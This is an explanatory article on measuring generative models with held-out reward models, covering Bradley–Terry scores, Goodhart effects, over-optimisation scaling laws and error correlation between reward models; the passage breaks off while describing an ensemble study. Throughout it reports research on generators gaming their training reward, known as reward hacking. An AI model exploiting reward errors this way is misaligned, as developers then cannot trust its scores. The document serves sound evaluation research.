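# Evaluating generative models with reward models not used in training

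## What does it mean to evaluate with a held-out reward model?

Evaluation with a held-out reward model is a way to measure whether a generative model's outputs have improved. A generative model, or generator, takes a prompt (a question, a description of a picture, a sentence to translate) and returns an output. It draws each output, called a sample, from a probability distribution, so sending the same prompt twice usually gives two different outputs. Developers often adjust a generator so that its samples score higher on a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. To find out whether the adjustment helped, they can score new samples with a held-out reward model, which is one that wasn't used in the adjustment.

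Evaluators hold out a reward model because the same kind of network is used both to train generators and to evaluate them. *DiT-Reward* (2026), which introduces a reward model for text-to-image generators, lists automatic evaluation among the uses of such models, along with reranking, reinforcement learning and preference optimisation. A developer with a good reward model has good reason to train on it, but it is then no longer an independent measure of the generator.

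### From pairs of answers to a score

Developers usually build reward models from comparisons, by showing people two or more answers and recording which one they choose. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on learning from human feedback, explains that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The annotator prefers an answer that names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other answer vaguely mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". Image services collect the same kind of data when they show a user several pictures for one prompt and log which one the user picks. The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown,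 so it may be poor or even incorrect.

The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that item $a$ beats item $b$ with probability $p_a/(p_a+p_b)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

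$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The network that computes $r$ is most commonly a pretrained language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to reduce the loss $-\log\sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all recorded pairs. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. Training therefore adjusts the network most on the pairs it ranks incorrectly.

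Only the gap between two scores enters this formula, and that is why the scores have no natural zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, put the point exactly: adding any constant $C(x)$ to all the scores for prompt $x$ leaves every predicted preference unchanged, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and a score of 3 for tax advice need not mean equal quality. Eisenstein and colleagues pinned their own scores down with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero, but that is only a convention. A score on its own is not a probability of being right either. Anyone who wants to read it as a confidence has to add a separate calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. (Reward models fitted to labels on single outputs, such as "toxic" or "not toxic",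 do not have this loose constant.)

The unit is a convention too. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model by assuming that the noise has a scale of one, so the scores in effect measure quality in units of the annotators' inconsistency. If one group of annotators chooses more erratically than another, a reward model fitted to its choices should show smaller gaps for the same difference in quality. This is harmless for many uses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun et al., 2024) argues that a reward model used for optimisation only needs to put answers in the right order, so any order-preserving transformation of the true reward will do. But evaluators cannot compare the raw scores of two reward models, because a 4 from one and a 2 from the other may indicate the same quality.

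### How a reward becomes a training reward

A reward model can shape a generator's outputs by several routes:

- In reinforcement learning, the generator produces samples, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO makes high-scoring samples more probable. A penalty on the KL divergence usually keeps the generator near its starting point.
- Backpropagation through the reward is common for image generators. Both networks are differentiable, so software can compute how each weight of the generator affects the score and change the weights directly.
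- Preference optimisation, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known form, works from pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. It needs no reward model inside the training loop, but developers often use one to decide which answer in each pair counts as better.
- Best-of-n leaves the weights alone. The system draws n samples for a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score.
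- Filtering of training data applies the same selection earlier. Developers keep the top-scoring samples and fine-tune the generator on them, after which a single draw can come close to best-of-n quality.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) adds reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model's scores shift the generator's word probabilities as it produces text.

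All of these make the scorer a training reward, even best-of-n, which involves no training. A scorer counts as a training reward if its scores helped decide which outputs the evaluator now sees. A team that saves ten versions of its generator and releases the one that scores highest on a "held-out" reward model has in effect run best-of-ten over generators, and it needs another scorer for the final measurement. A reward model that only labelled the pairs for DPO also counts, though this is easy to miss because the model doesn't appear in the training formula.

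### Bias and noise

An evaluation tries to estimate one number, the expected true quality of the generator's outputs:

$$Q = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,q(x,y)\,].$$

Here $D$ is the population of prompts that matter, $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is the generator's distribution of outputs for prompt $x$, and $q(x,y)$ is the true quality of output $y$, such as the average verdict of a defined group of readers. The formula averages over both the prompts and the generator's randomness. A generator that answers brilliantly half the time and badly the other half therefore has a middling $Q$, even if a demonstration happens to show only its good answers.

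Nobody can observe $q$ for every possible output. The evaluator draws some prompts, draws some samples for each, scores them with a reward model $r$ and averages. Call the result $\hat{R}$, and let $R$ be the average that the same reward model would give over endless prompts and samples. The error then splits in two:

$$\hat{R} - Q = \underbrace{(\hat{R} - R)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(R - Q)}_{\text{bias}}.$$

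(The subtraction makes sense only if $r$ and $q$ share a scale. The share of comparisons that a generator wins is the easiest such scale to arrange.)

Noise is random error, and it shrinks as the evaluator draws more samples. Drawing several samples per prompt averages out the generator's randomness, while using more prompts reduces the random error from the choice of prompts. Bias is the scorer's systematic error. It stays the same size however many samples are drawn, and only changing the scorer can reduce it.

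The bias tends to be upward when an evaluator uses the training reward. The reinforcement learning objective that Eisenstein and colleagues describe contains the same double average as the formula for $Q$, with $r$ in place of $q$, so training raises the score that this evaluator would report. Some of the increase can come from outputs that the reward model overrates, which is how over-optimisation begins. A held-out reward model also overrates some outputs, but the generator was not trained to produce those. How much bias the held-out model removes depends on the error correlation, meaning how far the two reward models err on the same outputs and in the same direction.

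Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the simplest version of this setup. They split their preference comparisons in half, fitted separate reward models to each half, trained generators against the "train" models and scored them with the "test" models. They also warned that the two sets of models might fail in correlated ways. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) applies the same idea to best-of-n, with two reward models fitted to separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. One selects the output, and the other is used to check whether the two models' scores diverge as n grows to 256. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as the evaluator. Because they had fitted it to the same data as the smaller models, they also had PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those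 preference data, compare the answers.

### Why new prompts are not enough

Developers test an ordinary classifier on examples absent from its training data, and those examples come with answers from an outside source, such as a doctor's diagnosis for each scan. Testing a generator on new prompts differs because the prompts come with no scores. If the reward model used in training supplies the scores, they will contain the same errors as they did in training. A generator that has learned a habit this reward model overrates will show the habit on new prompts too, and the reward model will overrate it again.

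*UniRL-Zero* (2025) trained an image generator on 50,000 prompts in the style of GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the objects its prompt asks for. None of these prompts overlapped with the test prompts, and the paper reports a higher GenEval score after training. Since the generator could not have memorised the test prompts, the result is good evidence that it meets GenEval's criteria more often on requests it has not seen. The result does not show whether the pictures improved by any standard that GenEval does not check.

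A held-out reward model applied only to the training prompts gives a less biased score for those prompts, but the generator may do worse on others. A careful evaluation therefore uses new prompts as well as a held-out reward model.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has tuned a chatbot against a training reward and wants to compare the tuned version with the original. She takes three new prompts: explain why leaves turn red, write a thank-you note to a neighbour, and summarise a refund policy in two lines. She samples two answers per prompt from each version and scores all twelve with both the training reward and a held-out reward model. All the numbers are invented.

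| Prompt | Training reward, original | Training reward, tuned | Held-out, original | Held-out, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red leaves | 0.2, 0.6 | 1.8, 2.2 | 6.0, 7.0 | 7.4, 6.6 |
| Thank-you note | 1.0, 1.4 | 2.4, 3.0 | 4.0, 4.6 | 5.0, 5.6 |
| Refund policy | −0.4, 0.2 | 1.1, 0.9 | 6.8, 7.6 | 6.2, 7.0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 6.3 |

The mean score rises by 1.4 under the training reward and by 0.3 under the held-out one. The two rewards have different units, so dividing 0.3 by 1.4 doesn't give the fraction of the gain that the held-out model confirms. Doubling every held-out score would turn 0.3 into 0.6 without changing the order of any two answers. The lack of a fixed zero matters less for a difference in means. If the held-out model scored every refund answer 10 points higher, both of its means would rise by the same amount, leaving the difference at 0.3. A difference in means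 is safe to interpret when one reward model scores both generators on the same prompts.

Win rate avoids the problem of units. Eisenstein and colleagues define it as the fraction of prompts on which the aligned generator's sample scores higher than one from the starting generator. With two samples from each version, the developer can compare every tuned answer with every original answer to the same prompt, which makes four comparisons per prompt and twelve in all. The tuned version wins all twelve, or 100%, under the training reward. Under the held-out model it wins three of four on leaves, four of four on the thank-you note and one of four on the refund policy, for a total of eight of twelve, or 67%. These percentages are comparable because both count the same twelve comparisons. However, a win rate ignores the size of each win or loss. On the refund policy, a win by 0.2 (7.0 against 6.8)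 counts as much as a loss by 1.4 (6.2 against 7.6), so it is useful to report the mean difference as well.

The held-out scores in the table are also noisy. If the developer had drawn only the first sample in each cell, the held-out model would have given a mean gain of 0.6 and two wins in three. With only the second sample, it would have given a gain of zero and one win in three. The training reward varies much less, with gains of 1.5 and 1.3 and three wins in three both times, but that isn't evidence that it is accurate.

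To see the bias, she needs to know the answers' true quality. Suppose a panel of readers judges the same twelve comparisons and prefers the tuned answer in six, or 50%. The training reward then overstates the win rate by 50 percentage points, and the held-out model overstates it by 17. Sampling noise cannot explain either gap, because the readers and both reward models judged identical answers. More samples would make all three percentages more stable, but there would still be no reason to expect them to agree.

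## Why does a generator score too high under its own training reward?

A generator scores too high under its training reward because selecting outputs for a high score also selects for the errors that raise the score. To see this, split the score of any output $y$ into two parts:

$$r(y) = q(y) + e(y).$$

Here $e$ is the reward model's error, measured on the same scale as the true quality $q$. An output can score highly because it is good, because its error is large and positive, or both. Reinforcement learning, best-of-n and the other methods of optimising a training reward use only the sum $q + e$, so the outputs they favour tend to have both higher quality and more positive errors than average.

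### Best of 16, worked through

Suppose that quality and error are independent across samples and that each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a random sample, the expected score and expected quality are both 0, so this reward model has no bias before selection.

Now the system draws 16 samples and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of true quality and error, which are independent standard normal variables, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. The largest of 16 standard normal draws is about 1.766 on average, so the chosen sample's expected score is $1.414 \times 1.766 \approx 2.50$. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of the apparent gain on average, or about 1.25.

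Selecting on true quality directly would have given 1.77. The errors thus do damage twice over, since the system ends up with a worse sample than it could have had and also reports a score twice as high as the sample deserves. Drawing more samples makes the overstatement larger:

| Samples drawn | Expected score of the chosen one | Expected true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
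| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The even split comes from giving quality and error the same variance. For independent normal variables with mean 0, the general rule is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = r \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If the error's standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, the fraction is 0.8. The best of 16 samples then has an expected score of 1.97 and an expected quality of 1.58. A more accurate reward model therefore selects better samples and overstates their quality less.

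The same formula suggests correcting the scores by multiplying each one by the fraction. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, calls this kind of error the easiest to beat because Bayesian reasoning is enough to correct it. But an evaluator can apply the correction only if she knows how large the errors are compared with the differences in quality, which requires measurements of true quality. She could avoid needing those measurements by using a second reward model with its own independent error. That error didn't affect which sample was chosen, so on average the second model would score the chosen sample at 1.25.

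### Can selection on error make quality fall?

In the normal model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, because the fraction in the formula is positive and constant. The third column of the table therefore never falls, even as the last column grows. Someone who only wanted the best available output should keep drawing samples.

Whether optimising the reward further keeps improving quality depends on how often very large reward errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compare light-tailed errors, which become rare very quickly as they get larger, with heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous. They prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise expected quality without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, an extremely high score is almost always due to one enormous error,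 and the expected quality of the selected outputs falls back to that of an unselected sample. It can't fall below that level while error and quality remain independent, because a better sample is always at least as likely as a worse one to get the top score.

Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model would also make the KL penalty ineffective, because a generator could put a tiny probability on outputs with enormous errors and greatly raise its average reward while barely changing its distribution. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. For example, the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence (nats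 are units based on natural logarithms) and raised the reward by less than 0.03. They add that the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also treats the score as the sum of quality and error, and examines how well scores predict quality among the top scorers only. If the errors are normally distributed, this correlation shrinks towards zero as the selection narrows, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, the correlation becomes negative, so a higher score among the top scorers predicts a worse output. The paper's rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors suggests that an overall correlation of 0.99 is high enough to select the top 14% of candidates safely, but no smaller fraction, and that selecting the top 1% requires a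 correlation of 0.99995.

### Goodhart's law

These are all cases of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial kinds, of which the first two matter most here.

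The best-of-16 example is a case of regressional Goodhart. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves outputs into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. That relationship may have been a simplification fitted over a narrow range, or it may actually change in the new region, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

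Answer length makes a convenient illustration, with invented numbers. Let $L$ be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and let its true quality be $6L - L^2$, which rises up to 300 words and falls afterwards. The annotators only compared answers of 50 to 150 words. Over that range the straight line $4L + 1$ fits very well and is never off by more than 0.25, so a reward model could learn it and pass any test on similar answers. Then training lengthens the answers:

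| Length in words | Reward | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 200 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 300 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| 400 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| 600 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The error here, $(L-1)^2$, is systematic rather than random, because every 600-word answer is overrated by the same amount. Past 300 words, the error grows faster than the reward, so further increases in reward lower quality. This is over-optimisation, which independent noise with light tails cannot produce.

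### Measuring the rise and fall

The standard measurement of over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring it with human judges would have taken a very large number of comparisons, because the effects are small and each setting needs its own measurement. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the ground truth.

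Gao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from a generator and labelled each pair by which answer scored higher under the gold model, which stands in for true quality. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they set 10% aside for validation. They then fitted "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. Using each proxy as the training reward, they optimised a generator by either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the original generator averaged 0. All the models used the GPT-3 architecture, and the generator usually had 1.2 billion parameters.

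They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. For best-of-n there is an exact formula,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 1.8 nats for $n = 16$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$, the largest value they tried. The gold score rose and then fell under both methods, and these two curves fitted it:

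$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, where the curve successfully predicted the results. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and they note that it probably fails near the starting point.

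The peak of the best-of-n curve follows from setting its slope to zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The gold score peaks at distance $\alpha/2\beta$, which a caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score itself. The gain falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice the peak distance. By the same steps, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with height $\beta d^{*}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

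With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-n peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to drawing about 147 samples. The gold score is 0.90 at $n = 16$, 1.00 at the peak and 0.66 at $n = 60{,}000$, where the system draws about 400 times as many samples as at the peak but gets worse answers.

Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted the proxy score well, but at large distances the score seemed to keep growing roughly in proportion to $d$. A developer who watched only the training reward would have seen steady progress both before and after the peak.

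Regressional Goodhart alone would make the gold score rise steadily with the proxy score, only less steeply. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" proves this for normal errors with the formula given above. Because the measured gold score fell, the paper attributes most of the $\beta$ term to extremal Goodhart. It infers the regressional part from $\alpha$, as the amount by which the gold score's initial slope falls short of the proxy score's slope. This is an interpretation, since the experiment never separated the two kinds of error directly. The length example shows how the $\beta$ term could arise, because its quality gain at a distance of $x$ hundred words from the starting length is $x(4 - x)$, the same form as the best-of-n curve.

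### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Under the extremal interpretation, this means that larger reward models remain accurate further from their training data.

Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. To check whether those proxies had too few training steps, Gao and colleagues trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. This didn't change the gold score, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

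The generator's size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter generator started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion parameters and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

Developers add a KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimisation, but in these experiments it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores by raising the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was equivalent to stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

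KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and it also over-optimised at a larger KL divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL budget that is safe for best-of-n therefore can't be carried over to PPO.

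If the fall comes from outputs leaving the region where the reward model was fitted, collecting fresh labels on the new outputs should postpone it. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and fits a new reward model before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$, so each doubling of the number of stages adds about $0.69\,\beta d$. The part of the loss that they attribute to regressional Goodhart remains. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes retraining on updated human feedback as slowing over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round.

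### The gold model is also a reward model

Treating the gold scores as the truth made the experiment affordable, but it left out the gold model's errors. One of the paper's sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" as the best of 10 samples, a sentence about tornadoes as the best of 100, and a sentence about potholes as the best of 30,000. The gold model scored these at 0.48, −0.34 and 0.55, so the experiment counts the pothole sentence as a better answer than "A sponge".

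The proxies also learned from the gold model's labels. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxies will learn to overrate them too. A generator that then writes longer answers will gain on both scores, and the experiment will count the change as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design misses a further source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. They also say that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate substantially with one another. The measured gap between proxy and gold is therefore probably smaller than the gap between a similar proxy and people, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

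### Later measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall without using a gold model to label the training data. They trained generators of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the generators' summaries with those in the dataset, and the generators' win rates rose and later fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose KL constraint, most runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. This is evidence that the fall is not just a by-product of Gao's labelling scheme, although GPT-4 is still a stand-in for human readers.

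Their results support a hump-shaped curve but don't establish its exact formula. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that generator size had a large effect. The 1-billion-parameter generator over-optimised almost at once, and the 6.9-billion-parameter one did so much less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this with the weak effect of generator size that Gao and colleagues reported, and notes that Gao's team tried only two sizes. The findings may be compatible, because DPO and its relatives use the generator's own probabilities to define the reward that training raises. A larger generator therefore also means a larger reward model, and in Gao's experiments generators over-optimised less against larger reward models.

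The most direct successor is *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), which takes up the question that Gao and colleagues left untidy, namely how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Its theoretical model treats each possible response as having an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the expected gain over the original generator is at most

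$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The best-of-16 example helps explain this bound. The largest of $m$ standard normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log m}$, and a KL budget of $K$ permits selection about as strong as taking the best of $e^K$ samples. Setting $m = e^K$ gives the $\sqrt{K}$ term, which matches the initial rise in Gao's curves. The other limit arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data contain no information about the rest, so even perfect use of the labels can only pick the best relevant response among those compared. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

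They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, fitted to $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection reached at any n. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a line in $M$. The peak therefore rises slowly with more data, since going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 11%.

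The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the same test, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. The 97% to 99% fits reported in the abstract cover only the noise-free experiments. The fits were 95% to 96% in the noisy experiments, where about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

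The theory also gives an upper limit on quality but doesn't explain why quality falls after its peak. The proxy in the proof scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, which includes the correction for noise described earlier. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers expected quality. Real proxies lack this correction and can be badly wrong about unfamiliar outputs. The experiments have the same main limitation as Gao's, because a reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores. Aouad and colleagues also approximated the effect of reinforcement learning by reweighting samples from the original generator, rather than training one. They leave tests with human preferences and trained generators to future work.

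## How much of the bias does a second reward model remove?

A held-out reward model removes the part of the bias that comes from errors it does not share with the training reward. The best-of-16 example shows how large that part is. Quality $q$ and the training reward's error $e_1$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system keeps the sample with the highest $q + e_1$. A held-out reward model scores the same samples at $q + e_2$, where $e_2$ has the same mean and standard deviation as $e_1$, is independent of $q$, and has correlation $\rho$ with $e_1$.

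Jointly normal errors of equal variance satisfy

$$e_2 = \rho\, e_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;u,$$

where $u$ is a standard normal variable independent of both $e_1$ and $q$. The selection used only $q$ and $e_1$, so it could not favour samples with a high $u$, and $u$ averages zero among the chosen samples. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[e_2 \mid \text{chosen}] = \rho\;\mathbb{E}[e_1 \mid \text{chosen}] \approx 1.25\,\rho.$$

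The chosen sample has an expected quality of 1.25 and an expected training reward of 2.50. The held-out model's verdict depends on $\rho$:

| Error correlation $\rho$ | Held-out score | Held-out overstatement | Gap between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 2.37 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0 |

Evaluating with a held-out reward model removes bias only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training reward model. If the correlation between the two models' errors is $\rho = 0.9$, using the held-out model removes a tenth of the bias.

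The last column matters because evaluators can see the two scores but not the true quality. The visible gap is $(1-\rho)$ times the training reward's overstatement, so it shrinks as the errors become more alike. A gap of 0.12 could mean that the training reward was nearly right, or that it was badly wrong and the held-out model was wrong in the same way. Evaluators who knew $\rho$ could recover the expected quality as $(r_2 - \rho\, r_1)/(1-\rho)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the average training and held-out scores. But at $\rho = 0.9$, dividing by 0.1 magnifies any noise in the numerator tenfold.

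The held-out overstatement also depends on the held-out model's accuracy. If the training reward's error has standard deviation $\sigma_1$ and the held-out model's has $\sigma_2$, the held-out overstatement is $\rho\,\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ times the training reward's. With $\rho = 0.5$, reducing $\sigma_2$ from $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_1/2$ lowers the held-out overstatement from 0.62 to 0.31. This is a reason to evaluate with a more accurate reward model, even if it is just as closely related to the training reward.

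### What the formula assumes

The correlation between the two models' errors has to hold among the outputs that optimisation favours, and a value measured on ordinary outputs may not apply to them. In the length example from the previous section, two reward models fitted to comparisons of 50- to 150-word answers would both learn nearly the same straight line. Their small errors on answers of that length might look unrelated. But both would score 600-word answers about 25 points too high, so the held-out model's score would include nearly all of the false gain. This can't happen if the errors are jointly normal, because the relation between them is then the same for large errors as for small ones.

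The formula also assumes that errors are independent of quality. If they are not, a held-out model can understate an improvement too. Suppose a real improvement of 1 raises the model's score by only 0.7. With $\rho = 0$, its score would rise by about 0.87 when the real gain is 1.25.

The size of the errors may also vary with quality. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a study of best-of-n selection, simulates reward models with the same overall correlation between score and quality, some with their largest errors on the best outputs and others with their largest errors on the worst. With enough samples, the top scores come from wherever the errors are largest, so selection picks the best outputs in the first case and the worst in the second, and the correlation alone can't show which will happen.

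The last assumption is that only the training reward affected the selection. If a developer releases a change only when the held-out score improves, she is also selecting on the held-out model's errors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a case with a single candidate whose true effect is $-e$, measured with normal noise of standard deviation $e$. The measurement is unbiased before selection. But if the candidate passes only when it measures above zero, the average error in the cases where it passes is about $1.53e$, so a true loss of $e$ appears on average to be an improvement of $0.53e$.

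### Splitting the preference data in two

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test on language models, with seven sizes of generator and seven sizes of reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. As described in the first section, they used half of the preference comparisons to train the reward models that supplied the training rewards and the other half to train the evaluators. Scores from different reward models have no common zero point, so the researchers subtracted each reward model's mean score on a fixed set of several thousand samples before comparing them.

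The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model gave the generator a higher mean score than the held-out model did. The paper shows the size of the gap only in a plot. Larger reward models were more robust, and generators trained against small ones eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter evaluator.

The early agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since a small gap can also come from a high $\rho$. Both halves came from the same data collection, in which 52-billion-parameter models wrote almost all the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues add that both sets of reward models started from language models with the same pretraining data, so the experiment may understate reward hacking. Bai and colleagues also limited answers in these runs to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, which left the generators little room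 to gain reward by writing longer ones.

The paper also compares reward scores with human judgement for a later generator. Crowdworkers talked with versions saved at different points in training and chose between their replies, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, a scale on which differences predict win rates. The reward model's predicted ratings were much too high. But during training, the generator wrote one reply at the end of an existing conversation, whereas in the human test the competing versions had written all the earlier replies. When the researchers ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, they found that this difference explained a significant part of the overestimate, so a gap between reward scores and human judgement is not always due to reward hacking.

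### Twenty-five reward models with nearly the same accuracy

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research asked how much of the error depends on which reward model one happens to train. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

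The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the article. On ordinary validation data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The 3-billion-parameter models picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the 25.

The reward models differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected. For each prompt, one reward model chose the best of up to 64 samples. The chosen sample was then scored by that model, by models that shared its pretraining, and by models that did not.

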